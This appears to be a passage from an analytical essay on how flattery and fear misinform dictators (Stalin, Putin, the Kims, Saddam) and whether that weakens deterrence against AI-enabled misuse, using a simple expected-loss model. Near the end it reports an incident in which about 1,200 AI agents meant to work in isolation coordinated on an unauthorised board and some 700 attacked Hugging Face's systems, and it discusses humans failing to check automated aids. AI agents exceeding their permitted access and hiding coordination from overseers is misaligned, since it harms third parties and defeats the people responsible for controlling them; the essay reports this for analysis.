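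The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was responsible for much of the Kremlin's intelligence on Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022, citing Ukrainian and Western officials, that the service had told the Kremlin many Ukrainians would welcome Russian troops, although polls conducted for the FSB suggested that large numbers would resist. The Post also reported that shortly before the invasion, FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave the city but leave their keys behind. At least some officers therefore believed the optimistic forecast. The officials who gave this account were at war with Russia or supporting Ukraine, and historians have no recordings like Saddam's tapes to check it against.

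The men planning the invasion of Ukraine could have read public warnings against it. In early February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, published an article in a Russian military newspaper warning that Ukrainians would fight and that nobody would win the war in a few hours. Leonid Ivashov, a retired general, publicly called on Putin to resign rather than start the war. Many of the officers who had to carry out the invasion learned of the plan only days or hours beforehand, so they could not have objected.

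Western experts, who didn't have to fear Putin, also expected a quick Russian victory. American officials told Congress that Kyiv might fall within 72 hours. Scott Berrier, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, later admitted to the Senate that he had wrongly questioned Ukraine's will to fight. Flattery therefore can't fully explain Putin's error, because even an honest adviser might have told him that his army could take Kyiv.

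Fear and flattery probably distorted Putin's expectations for the first battle less than his expectations for what would follow it. American officials who thought Kyiv would fall often expected a long insurgency afterward, whereas Putin seems to have expected most Ukrainians to accept a new government. French intelligence correctly judged that conquering Ukraine would do Russia great harm, but it assumed that Putin saw this too and would therefore choose another option.

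The United States tried to deter Putin. In November 2021 the CIA's director, William Burns, travelled to Moscow to warn him of the consequences of invading Ukraine, and President Biden threatened severe economic sanctions. But in December Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Putin had built up more than $600 billion in reserves, partly as protection against sanctions. He expected some punishment but underestimated it. His foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody had predicted the West would freeze about half of that money.

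Putin therefore defied a threat he mostly understood, because he expected an easy victory and thought he could withstand the punishment. In terms of the deterrence condition, he overestimated the gain and had little reason to think the response would end his rule. He was right that sanctions alone would not remove him. The most serious challenge to his rule came from his own side in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group, sent an armed column towards Moscow in a dispute over how the generals were running the war. The revolt ended within about a day. Putin had probably not foreseen that the invasion would endanger him in this way.

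### Why Putin stopped at NATO's border

Most Western weapons for Ukraine came through Poland, and many passed through a single airport at Rzeszów. Russia had missiles that could reach the airport and a strong military reason to use them. On 13 March 2022, Russia bombed a Ukrainian training base about 15 miles from the Polish border, killing dozens of people. But in the years that followed, it did not openly bomb the airport or the supply routes on the Polish side.

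Deterrence best explains why Putin attacked Ukraine but not Poland. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and three of them have nuclear weapons. Putin may also have expected an attack on Poland to bring Ukraine even more weapons, but then he would still have been deterred by the likely response. He could misjudge Ukraine completely and still see that Poland had a promise of defense that Ukraine lacked.

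NATO's threat of retaliation restrained Putin only partly, and it seems to have restrained him most from acts that he could not plausibly deny. Western governments blame Russia for arson and sabotage across Europe, including incendiary parcels that caught fire at cargo depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Moscow denied targeting Poland.

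It is hard to say why Putin did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The risk seemed greatest in the autumn of 2022, after his army had collapsed in the Kharkiv region. He said in September that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and was not bluffing. American officials warned him of catastrophic consequences, in public and in private, and CIA director William Burns repeated the warning to Sergei Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, in Ankara that November.

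Putin had other reasons to hold back. Ukraine's forces were spread out, so one small nuclear weapon might have achieved little on the battlefield. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and Russia badly needed Chinese trade. Putin could also mobilise 300,000 more men and bomb Ukraine's power stations, and he did both. In October he said that a nuclear strike on Ukraine made no political or military sense. He may have said this to calm foreign governments, but it also described his situation fairly.

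Putin also never faced the situation in which American officials most feared a nuclear strike, which was Ukraine trapping his army near the city of Kherson. He withdrew the army across the Dnipro River in November 2022. That he did not use nuclear weapons is therefore weaker evidence for deterrence than his restraint towards Poland, where he had an obvious target and did not attack it. It is also little evidence of what he would do if he expected to lose power, and Saddam's restraint in 1991 has the same limitation.

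At the same public event in October 2022, someone asked Putin to compare his situation with the Cuban missile crisis. He replied that he could not imagine himself in Khrushchev's role, but Radchenko and Zubok write that in both cases the generals kept quiet about the gap between what the leader wanted and what was happening on the ground.

### Personal rule and the time to correct a mistake

Stalin and Putin held the most personal power and made the worst mistakes. Khrushchev falls between them and the leaders of 1983. He could overrule Mikoyan, but Mikoyan could keep arguing without fearing for his life, and Khrushchev's colleagues held his decision to deploy missiles to Cuba against him when they removed him in 1964. The leaders of 1983 shared power most widely and, whatever they feared, did not act on a false warning of nuclear attack. One would expect this order if one-man rule made errors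 worse.

Four cases can't prove it, though, partly because the dangers were different. Stalin and Putin misjudged conventional wars. When the danger was nuclear, Soviet and Russian leaders became careful under every kind of regime. Even Stalin, when he approved the Korean War in 1950, tried to avoid fighting the United States openly. Khrushchev might still have withdrawn his missiles from Cuba if he had ruled as Stalin did.

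The Cuban missile crisis was the only one of these cases in which clear danger corrected a leader's false beliefs in time. Khrushchev had several days to reconsider because Kennedy chose a blockade instead of an immediate attack, and he could retreat without losing power because Kennedy offered him something in return. Stalin had no time to reconsider because he did not accept that Germany was attacking until the invasion had begun. Putin learned within weeks that he could not take Kyiv, but by then he had started a war that he was unwilling to lose. In September 2022 he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although his army did not fully control any of them.

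## What is known of North Korean decisions

Stalin also had a part in North Korea's worst misjudgment, the invasion of South Korea in June 1950. Kim Il Sung planned it and Stalin approved it, and historians can follow their discussions in Soviet records. Russian President Boris Yeltsin gave some of these records to South Korea, which released them shortly after Kim's death in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*.

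Soviet and East European archives also record what Kim told his allies in later crises. He wanted weapons and money from them, so he had reason to exaggerate the dangers he faced. To learn about his son, Kim Jong Il, and his grandson, Kim Jong Un, outsiders rely on defectors, state media and foreigners who negotiated with them. Few of the defectors ever met either man. Historians have no recordings comparable to Saddam's tapes for any of the three rulers.

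### How Stalin came to approve the invasion

Kim Il Sung asked Stalin for permission to attack in March 1949. He said that his army was stronger and that southerners would help it. Stalin replied that Kim's army was not clearly superior and that American troops, still in the South, would interfere. Donggil Kim (2011) counts 48 such requests that Stalin turned down before the end of 1949.

At that time Stalin overestimated the American threat. *Should We Fear This?* (Weathersby 2002) describes how he decided that the United States was withdrawing its troops so that South Korea would be free to invade the North. In fact, American officers had told the South Koreans that they would lose their American advisers and aid if they attacked. Terentii Shtykov, the Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, had agents in Seoul who would have known how much the American and South Korean governments disagreed. But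 he repeated Stalin's theory back to him with extra detail, perhaps to protect himself.

Other Soviet officials saw the danger of an invasion. In September 1949 Andrei Gromyko and Nikolai Bulganin drafted a refusal of one of Kim's plans, warning that the Americans could take the matter to the United Nations, blame the North and get approval to send troops. Almost exactly this happened nine months later. But Stalin had already decided against the plan, so they took no risk by giving the warning.

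*Telegram Shtykov to Vyshinsky on a Luncheon* (1950) records that at an official lunch on 17 January 1950, a slightly drunk Kim told Soviet diplomats that he lay awake thinking about unification and might lose the people's trust if it took too long. He said his army could be in Seoul within days. Stalin replied in *Telegram from Stalin to Shtykov* (1950) that he was ready to help as long as there was not "too great a risk".

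Kim then went to Moscow. A Soviet summary of the April talks, quoted by Weathersby, gives Stalin's reasons for changing his mind. The communists had won in China, which could now spare troops for Korea, and the Americans had not fought to prevent that victory. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb and a new alliance with China. Information from the United States also suggested that the mood there was against interfering. Weathersby thinks a spy may have shown Stalin a secret American strategy paper that left Korea outside the area the United States planned to defend.

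Stalin still asked whether the Americans would interfere. Kim assured him that the war would be over in three days, before they could react, and that the South would rise up. His foreign minister, Pak Hon-yong, promised that 200,000 party members would lead the uprising. Yet at the January lunch Kim had said, "Partisans will not decide the question." He may only have meant that guerrillas could not win without his army, but he also had an obvious motive to tell Stalin whatever would get him permission. Stalin's bad information here came more from an eager ally than from frightened subordinates.

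North Korean troops did take Seoul in three days, but the South Korean government kept fighting, there was no mass uprising, and President Truman sent American forces within a week. By October they had broken Kim's army and were advancing into the North. On 13 October Stalin told Kim that further resistance was hopeless and that he should evacuate his forces to China or the Soviet Union. Kim was ready to obey, but he kept his country because Mao decided the next day to send Chinese troops.

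Kim had started a war that almost ended his rule, apparently without seeing the danger. He had counted on Chinese help if he needed it, and eventually got it, so he was not completely reckless. His power was also still limited, since he did not yet control the security apparatus and needed Stalin's permission to attack.

### Whether the United States had made a threat

On 12 January 1950 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American "defensive perimeter" that ran through Japan and the Philippines and left out South Korea. He said that countries beyond it would have to rely first on themselves and then on the United Nations. Critics later accused him of inviting North Korea's invasion. *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined* (Matray, 2002) argues that the speech had little effect, because Stalin kept worrying about American intervention until the war began. Other historians,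 citing an interview with a former Soviet official, say that Stalin studied the speech carefully and that it influenced him.

Whatever effect Acheson's speech had, nobody in Washington had told Stalin or Kim that the United States would fight for South Korea. As with Kuwait in 1990, there was no clear threat for a dictator to ignore. Stalin understood American policy fairly well, but Truman changed it once the invasion began.

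Weathersby blames the form of the attack for much of that reaction. The original plan began with a local fight on the Ongjin peninsula, which would help hide who had started the war. On 21 June Kim reported that the South had learned of the plan and proposed attacking along the whole border instead. Stalin agreed the same day. He did not foresee that a massive surprise invasion would remind Western leaders of the start of the Second World War.

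In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Donggil Kim and William Stueck debate a letter Stalin sent to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, in August 1950. Stalin told Gottwald that the war was usefully distracting the United States from Europe. Kim thinks the letter is evidence that Stalin wanted the Americans to intervene. If he is right, Stalin did not misjudge them. Stueck regards the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally after the fact. His reading fits the earlier telegrams better. Days before the invasion, Stalin refused to let Soviet personnel sail on the landing ships in case it gave the Americans a pretext to interfere.

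Fear of the United States restrained Stalin throughout the war. He told Kim beforehand that Soviet troops would not come to his aid, and in October 1950 he was willing to lose North Korea rather than send them. In *Stalin's Fear of America*, an interview with American RadioWorks, Weathersby traces this fear to Stalin's narrow escape in 1941. So although he badly misjudged whether the Americans would fight for Korea, he still avoided a direct war with them.

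### Provocations from 1968 to 2010

Kim Il Sung never launched another full invasion, but in January 1968 he sent about thirty commandos to kill the South Korean president, Park Chung Hee. The historian Sergey Radchenko thinks Kim expected the chaos after the killing to bring his sympathisers to power in the South. The raid failed, and it united South Koreans against him. He had misjudged southern opinion in much the same way in 1950.

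That same month the North Korean navy seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, killing one crew member and capturing 82. The Soviet leadership had no warning and feared that Kim wanted to drag it into a war. On 26 February Brezhnev told Kim's defence minister that their alliance was defensive and that Moscow opposed starting a war. A few days later Kim told the Soviet ambassador that he was against "military hysteria", and the crisis eased.

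Kim refused to release the crew until the United States apologised. Radchenko's *We will fight them to the last man* recounts that the North Korean foreign minister was sure Washington would give in, because if it started a war it would get back only corpses. He was right. *An Unusual Role* (Yungblud, 2021) reports that American officials had concluded that force would be futile and might escalate unpredictably. After 11 months an American general signed an apology, which he disavowed at once, and the crew went home.

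In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. The defence minister told the Soviets that the Americans were bogged down in Vietnam and not ready for another war. He was right, since President Nixon did not retaliate. Radchenko calls this policy "carefully calibrated militancy". He also thinks Kim was not bluffing about fighting to the last man, but that is harder to establish, since North Korean officials would have told Soviet diplomats the same thing if he had been bluffing.

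Kim fared less well after the killings at Panmunjom in August 1976. North Korean soldiers attacked a group trimming a tree in the jointly run border area and killed two American officers with axes and clubs. Three days later American and South Korean troops returned to cut down the tree, with bombers in the air and an aircraft carrier on its way. The North Koreans did not interfere, and Kim sent a message the same day calling the killings regrettable. DeLateur's *Murder at Panmunjom*, a study of the American commander's part in the crisis, treats the tree-cutting operation as a model of how to control a crisis.

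North Korea also proposed dividing the border area between the two sides. Its propaganda stopped linking the defeat of an aggressor to the unification of Korea, according to a report of 31 August in the Digital Archive (1976). In October, Kim told a visiting East German delegation that the United States had staged the incident to harm North Korea, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1976). If the killings harmed his interests, someone on his side miscalculated, but it is unclear whether he ordered them or the guards acted on their own.

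In March 2010, when Kim Jong Il ruled North Korea, a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. In November, North Korean artillery openly shelled Yeonpyeong Island, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korea returned fire, but the fighting ended after that exchange.

The crisis ended as it did partly through luck. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, writes in his memoirs that South Korea originally planned a much larger retaliation with aircraft and artillery, and that American leaders spent days talking it out of the plan. South Korea then reinforced the island and held another firing exercise there in December. North Korea threatened to respond, but then declared the drill not worth a reaction.

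North Korea's rulers correctly judged that their enemies would hold back in 1968, 1969 and 2010, and they backed down in 1976 when their enemies showed force. These are the decisions of rulers who know roughly how far they can go. But each success could also persuade a ruler that his enemies will always hold back, as surviving the 1991 war seems to have persuaded Saddam.

### Kim Jong Un's confrontation and summit with Trump

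Kim Jong Un tested his first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. In August President Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". McDermott notes that this did not stop the tests. In September Kim tested his most powerful nuclear device yet. Kim evidently doubted that Trump would start a war over a test, and Trump did not start one.

Kim was more careful about American territory. After Trump's threat, his army announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. Kim inspected the plan and said he would watch the Americans a little longer. He then fired missiles over Japan, but never near Guam. Trump's threat may have deterred him, or the plan may always have been a bluff.

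The regime seems to have known that it did not understand Trump. *The Washington Post* reported in September 2017 that North Korean officials had been trying to meet Republican-linked analysts in Washington to ask what he meant. The regime was therefore not relying entirely on flattery, although nobody knows what information reached Kim.

Kim misjudged Trump at their summit in Hanoi in February 2019. He travelled there by train for more than two days and offered to close his main nuclear site, Yongbyon, if the United Nations lifted its most damaging sanctions. Trump refused and left early. American officials said that Kim's negotiators had had no authority to discuss the nuclear programme before the summit. Because Kim had kept the subject for himself, they had no chance to find out beforehand that his offer would fail.

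Trump had also given Kim some reason for optimism by suspending military exercises with South Korea after their first meeting in 2018. The mistake in Hanoi damaged Kim's prestige but did not endanger his rule. He gave Washington until the end of 2019 to make a better offer and hinted at something dramatic if it did not. The deadline passed, and he did not test another intercontinental missile until 2022.

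### The nuclear law of 2022

In September 2022 North Korea's parliament passed a law on the use of nuclear weapons. The law gives Kim sole command of them, but if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike must follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The law also permits a nuclear strike if an attack on the leadership, even a conventional one, appears imminent.

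The automatic strike resembles the order that Saddam planned to leave in 1991 in case he was killed. It is meant to convince the United States and South Korea that they cannot safely remove Kim, and South Korea does have plans to strike the North's leadership in a war. But the strike would require Kim to let some officers launch nuclear weapons without him, and rulers who fear a coup rarely trust officers that much. Outsiders do not know whether he has made such arrangements or only announced them.

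The provision about an imminent attack depends much more on accurate information. Someone has to tell Kim that an attack is coming, and an intelligence officer may think it safer to report a false alarm than to miss a real attack. KGB officers abroad had the same incentive under Operation RYaN, but Soviet leaders could check their reports against those of a spy inside NATO. It is unknown whether Kim has a comparable source.

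### Maduro, Iran and the value of restraint

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026. North Korea's foreign ministry called the raid "the most serious form of encroachment of sovereignty" and said it showed America's "rogue and brutal nature". North Korea fired several ballistic missiles the same day, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea 'strongly' denounces U.S. capture of Venezuela's Maduro* (2026). The launch may have been a response, but missile tests take time to prepare.

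KBS World's *N. Korea Condemns US Action in Venezuela as Sovereignty Violation* cites analysts who say the raid may strengthen Kim's belief that he needs nuclear weapons to survive. The ministry itself did not say that such weapons would have kept Maduro safe, but the analysts' interpretation is a reasonable guess, because North Korean state media had drawn that lesson from the fall of Saddam and Qaddafi years earlier.

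The evidence about Iran is even thinner. The Jerusalem Post's *Kim Jong Un* reports that in June 2026, months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Kim told his party's Central Committee that "gangster-like" greed was making conflicts around the world more violent. Both attacks fit that description, but so could several other conflicts. The News International's *Kim Jong Un defends North Korea’s nuclear status* (2026) reports that he also called for steadily expanding the nuclear forces. Park (2026), in *North Korea plays US-China rivalry card to justify ‘irreversible’ nuclear status*, cites analysts who think North Korea was seeking Russian and Chinese support because it expected American pressure to disarm once the Iran conflict wound down.

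These events probably confirmed what Kim already believed about giving up his weapons, though no one can measure whether they strengthened that belief. Their effect on how he might use the weapons is harder to predict. If he thinks his arsenal protects him from Maduro's fate, he can be patient. But a successful raid on another head of state would also make him more likely to believe a report that the Americans were coming for him.

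### A careful survivor or an uninformed one

Kim Jong Un's behaviour fits that of a careful survivor fairly well. He inherited power in his twenties, removed potential challengers, and has not attacked the South on the scale of 2010. He takes more risks when he can deny involvement. In February 2017 two women killed his half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face in a crowded Malaysian airport. The United States blamed the North Korean government, which denied responsibility. If the accusation is correct, Kim was willing to use a chemical weapon abroad for a small purpose and expected to survive the response.

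Kim Jong Un's executions of senior officials give others a good reason to keep bad news to themselves. In 2013 he had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed, one of the few people senior enough to argue with him. But reports of other purges are often unreliable. In 2016 South Korean officials said that Kim had executed the army's chief of staff, Ri Yong Gil, who appeared at a party congress three months later. After the 2019 Hanoi summit, a South Korean newspaper reported that a senior negotiator, Kim Yong Chol, was in a labour camp, but within days state media showed him at a concert with Kim Jong Un.

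Some bad news does reach Kim. In January 2021 he told a party congress that his economic plan had fallen far short in almost every sector. In May 2025 he watched a new destroyer tip over at its launch in Chongjin, so nobody could have hidden the failure from him. He called the accident a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials. The arrests may have led engineers to take more care, or to hide faults he cannot see for himself.

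Such fear would distort what Kim hears about his own weapons more than what he hears about American power. American threats are public, and his family has told the country for decades that the United States wants to destroy it, so he is unlikely to forget that a nuclear attack on an American ally could end his rule. He could more easily believe a false promise that a weapon would work or that nobody could trace it.

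The most useful missing evidence would be a case in which Kim gave up an attack he wanted to make because someone warned him against it. No such case is publicly known, but he would have had little reason to publicise one.

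## Whether the evidence carries over to AI misuse

Kim Jong Un could see for himself that his destroyer had tipped over, but he would depend on his experts to tell him whether a new pathogen would spread back into North Korea or whether a foreign laboratory could trace it to him. A ruler who orders a catastrophic attack with AI would normally believe that the weapon will work, that it won't harm his own country, that nobody will trace it to him, and that it won't provoke ruinous retaliation.

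The dictator doesn't need to hold all four beliefs. He has no reason to fear retaliation if he is sure that nobody can trace the attack, or that the victim won't dare to respond even if it is traced to him.

### The four beliefs and the historical record

The deterrence condition has room for all four. The ruler refrains when p × L > B, where p is the chance, as he sees it, that acting ends his rule. Let w be the chance that the weapon works and G the value of success to him, so that B is w × G. Let r be the chance that a rebound brings him down, t the chance that somebody traces the attack, and k the chance that the reply to a traced attack removes him. If these risks are independent, and he is safe as long as he does nothing, then

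p = r + (1 − r) × t × k

A rebound hurts a dictator whether or not anyone retaliates, so underestimating r weakens self-deterrence. Underestimating t or k weakens deterrence by punishment, and overestimating w weakens deterrence by denial.

| Decision | Would it work? | Would anyone trace it? | Would a ruinous reply follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades the South, 1950 | Kim Il Sung wrongly expected to win in days | An early plan would have helped hide who started it | He missed the danger, which almost ended his rule |
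| Khrushchev sends missiles to Cuba, 1962 | He got missiles onto the island | He wrongly expected to hide them until they were ready | He misjudged Kennedy, then backed down |
| Saddam invades Kuwait, 1990 | His army took the country | He acted openly | He overrated his army but rightly expected to keep power |
| Saddam withholds gas, 1991 | Hussein Kamil told him that everything was ready | Nobody would have doubted who fired it | He probably feared one |
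| A torpedo sinks the *Cheonan*, 2010 | The ship sank | Investigators blamed North Korea | None followed, partly through luck |
| Putin invades Ukraine, 2022 | He wrongly expected a quick victory | He acted openly | He underestimated the sanctions but kept power |

Most of these decisions depended on what the ruler believed about his own strength and how others would respond. Few depended on whether he thought an attack could be traced to him, because an invading army is easy to identify. North Korea has denied attacks such as the sinking of the *Cheonan* and the 1987 bombing of a South Korean airliner, which killed 115 people. But even these attacks are weak evidence of whether Kim thinks he could kill thousands anonymously.

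None of the decisions in the table depended on fear that a weapon would harm the side using it. The nearest test is Japan's biological warfare in China. In 1942, Japanese troops reportedly entered an area their own side had contaminated, and large numbers of them fell ill. Japan failed to protect its own soldiers even though it had more practical experience with biological weapons than any other country.

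### What writers on dictators and AI have studied

Few writers have asked whether misinformed rulers would be harder to deter from misusing AI. Most writers on dictators and AI ask whether it helps a ruler control his own subjects. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that a ruler's ideology shapes what his officials build machine-learning systems to look for, so the results reflect his own prejudices, which he then takes for facts. They mention Putin's misjudgment of Ukraine only as an example of how badly autocracies learn. They are mainly concerned that discontent may build up at home until it is too late to fix.

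Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The paper argues that frightened citizens behave more cautiously, so their data contain less useful information and an AI system trained on that data performs worse. This argument carries over poorly to deterrence, because Kim's police cannot frighten American generals and newspapers into hiding what they think.

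Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a system for predicting who is dangerous needs a threshold for acting. If the threshold is too low, the police punish harmless people and provoke a backlash. If it is too high, they miss real opponents. An officer using AI to watch for an incoming missile attack would face the same choice, but the paper is about repression.

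In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) comes closer, because he considers what autocrats might do with AI in their nuclear forces. He is concerned because they distrust their soldiers, rather than because their advisers flatter them. He also thinks the evidence about AI's effect on nuclear stability is too thin to support even a weak empirical claim. No outsider has yet been able to study a dictator deciding whether to use an AI-assisted weapon of mass destruction, so most of what we can say about such decisions comes from reasoning about incentives.

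### An AI-assisted pathogen

Suppose a weapons chief tells his ruler that AI has helped his team design a pathogen that will spare their own population. A few biologists in the programme would know how uncertain that claim was, and they could not confirm it without releasing the pathogen. Epidemiologists elsewhere in the country might see the flaw at once, but they probably would not know the programme existed.

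A biologist who objected would threaten his colleagues' jobs and annoy his director, and he might also contradict the ruler. The political scientist Yelena Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that Putin predicted in 2012 that new kinds of weapon would surpass nuclear ones, and that he expected genetic science to contribute to them. A Russian scientist who called genetic weapons a dead end would be contradicting that public prediction, though it does not show that Putin wants a genetic weapon or thinks one would work.

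The ruler might even be slow to learn that the disease had come back. Farrell and his co-authors recount how China built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS outbreak of 2003. But when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished a doctor who had warned of it and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases until important political meetings were over. Officials who hid a natural outbreak would have at least as much reason to hide one their own government had caused.

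Richard Nixon had better advice, from experts who could speak freely, but fear of biological weapons was not his only reason for renouncing them in 1969. He cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is a nearly pure example of self-deterrence. Biberman adds that Nixon also saw little military use for them and hoped that giving them up would soften criticism of the tear gas and herbicides his army was using in Vietnam.

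Biberman thinks that genetic weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because, unlike a nuclear explosion, a genetic attack might leave no visible sign, and doctors might not recognise it for some time. Eva Siegmann similarly argues in the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024) that nuclear deterrence depends on identifying the attacker quickly, and that the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how hard this can be with a disease. She concludes that deterrence by punishment does not apply to biological weapons, and she would rather deny an attacker success by detecting outbreaks early and preparing for them.

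These arguments are strong against a threat that relies on laboratory evidence alone. But a victim could also learn the truth from an intercepted message or a defector, as the United Nations learned more about Iraq's weapons after Hussein Kamil fled in 1995. A ruler who released a pathogen would have to spend the rest of his life trusting everyone who had worked on it. Rulers who fear plots are usually bad at trusting people, though a good liar might still persuade such a ruler that no evidence would survive.

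If someone did trace the attack, the response would also be hard to predict. Siegmann notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, and Britain specifically names biological attacks. But *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, a study based on workshops at the US National Defense University in 2025, finds that the United States has an incomplete strategy for deterring biological attacks and has not fully communicated it. A ruler who doubted that a ruinous response would follow might therefore not be misinformed.

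A ruler who stops fearing retaliation may still be deterred by fear of disease, and the reverse is also true. For illustration, suppose that L is 100, G is 20 and the pathogen has an even chance of working, so B is 10. If r is 0.3, t is 0.5 and k is 0.6, then p is 0.51, and a well-informed ruler refrains because he expects to lose 51. If his weapons chief convinces him that nobody can trace the pathogen, he still fears the disease and expects to lose 30. If the chief instead convinces him that the pathogen will spare his own people, he still fears retaliation and again expects to lose 30. Either loss exceeds B, so he attacks only if he believes both claims.

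Both promises would probably come from the same few people, and a ruler who trusts them about one will tend to trust them about the other. He might also fear an epidemic less than his subjects do. COVID-19 killed millions of people but did not bring down Putin, Xi or Kim. If a ruler with a bunker and a private supply of vaccine puts r at 0.05, the false promise that nobody can trace the attack is enough by itself, because his expected loss falls to 5.

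### A cyberattack that may spread

The programmers who write a program to shut down a neighbour's power grid know how it copies itself, while engineers in the ruler's own banks and power stations know which foreign software and networks they rely on. Secrecy keeps the two groups apart, so perhaps nobody sees the full risk that the program will spread back to the ruler's own country. The programmers also have a reason not to examine that risk closely, since reliable limits take time to build and might make the weapon less effective.

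In May 2017, a program called WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including China. In December, the United States publicly blamed North Korea, whose main ally is China. In June 2017, another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. American and British officials publicly blamed the Russian military the following February. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, and it is unclear whether either country's ruler knew how far the program might spread.

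NotPetya spread back to Russia, where it cost companies money but did not threaten Putin's power, so a ruler who thought only of himself would have had little reason to hold back. Foreign governments responded mainly with sanctions and criminal charges, so anyone who had told Kim or Putin to expect no ruinous retaliation would have been right.

A ruler might expect an equally mild reply to a much worse attack. Cutting off power to hospitals for weeks in winter could kill thousands of people. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a destructive enough attack on infrastructure, but nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be. A ruler who had got away with several smaller attacks might dismiss that hint, much as Saddam dismissed American power after surviving the 1991 Gulf War.

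With L and B still at 100 and 10, suppose that the true values for a large cyberattack are 0.02 for r, 0.7 for t and 0.2 for k. The ruler expects to lose about 16, which is slightly more than B, so he refrains. If his advisers persuade him that t is only 0.1, he expects to lose about 4, which is less than B, so he attacks. One false belief is enough to change his decision in this example, because the fear of a rebound adds almost nothing to his expected loss.

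A recent case suggests that tracing an attack by AI agents is slow but possible. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not find until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

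OpenAI needed a week even though it could examine its own records and had no enemy trying to mislead it. A foreign government investigating a hostile state would have a harder job. An adviser could cite the delay as evidence that such attacks are hard to trace, but a week is far less time than governments took to publicly blame anyone for WannaCry or NotPetya. A government under attack might also feel unable to wait even a week, and might retaliate against the wrong country.

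### An agent with authority to act

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps without asking for instructions at each one. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) examines agents that could plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that any state had deployed one, and they thought such an agent's weakest part was its ability to decide for itself how to achieve its objective. The attack on Hugging Face is a sign that this weakness has shrunk, although OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test and nobody had built them as weapons.

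Dubber and Lazar expect some states to want a "cyber dead hand", an automatic system that would retaliate if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. They think it would appeal most to small powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Kim already has nuclear weapons and a law that provides for automatic retaliation, so he has less need for a cyber dead hand than most leaders. Dubber and Lazar also think wanting such a deterrent will lead states to deploy AI agents before fully testing them.

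Horowitz gives a reason that applies more directly to personalist rulers. A pilot can turn his aircraft against the regime, and a missile officer can refuse to fire. If software does more of the work, a ruler needs fewer people and can fill the remaining posts with loyalists. Horowitz therefore thinks autocrats may accept more dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces than democracies would. He adds that governments have more reason to automate if they doubt their weapons would survive a first strike, and he names North Korea as one that might be tempted.

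Horowitz also explains why this may not happen. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they especially want to control the ones that can cause mass destruction. An autocrat who centralises power may not want to hand any of it to a machine. France, China, Britain and the United States have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Horowitz does not include Russia or North Korea in this group, and he treats Russia's interest in a nuclear-armed underwater drone as a large exception to the usual caution.

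The caution of the armed forces helps only if the ruler has to listen to them. Egorov and Sonin describe regimes in which better-informed subordinates cannot stop a bad decision. An officer who warns such a ruler that an AI agent might exceed its orders is also arguing that human officers should keep their authority. A ruler who bought the agent because he distrusts officers may take that as a reason to deploy it sooner.

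The engineers who tested the agent would normally know most about how it might fail, but they may not know enough. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff did not yet know what the agents were doing, so they had no warning to hide from the company's leaders. A dictator's engineers could likewise assure him in good faith that an agent would stay within its orders.

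People who supervise a machine can also lose the habit of checking it. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants watched a display for events, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid had not flagged and followed its bad recommendations even when other instruments plainly contradicted it. The problem would be worse for nuclear warning, because there is no record of real nuclear attacks and developers would have to train an AI system on simulated ones.

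A false belief about what an AI agent will do can defeat deterrence even when the ruler judges the punishment correctly. He may fully believe that shutting down a hospital system would bring ruin on him, and still approve the agent because he thinks it will attack only a military network. Once the agent is running, a new foreign threat can restrain it only if the ruler can still stop the agent. A drone that ignores its orders eventually runs out of fuel, but Dubber and Lazar point out that software has no such limit and can copy itself to other machines.

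### Accidents nobody intended

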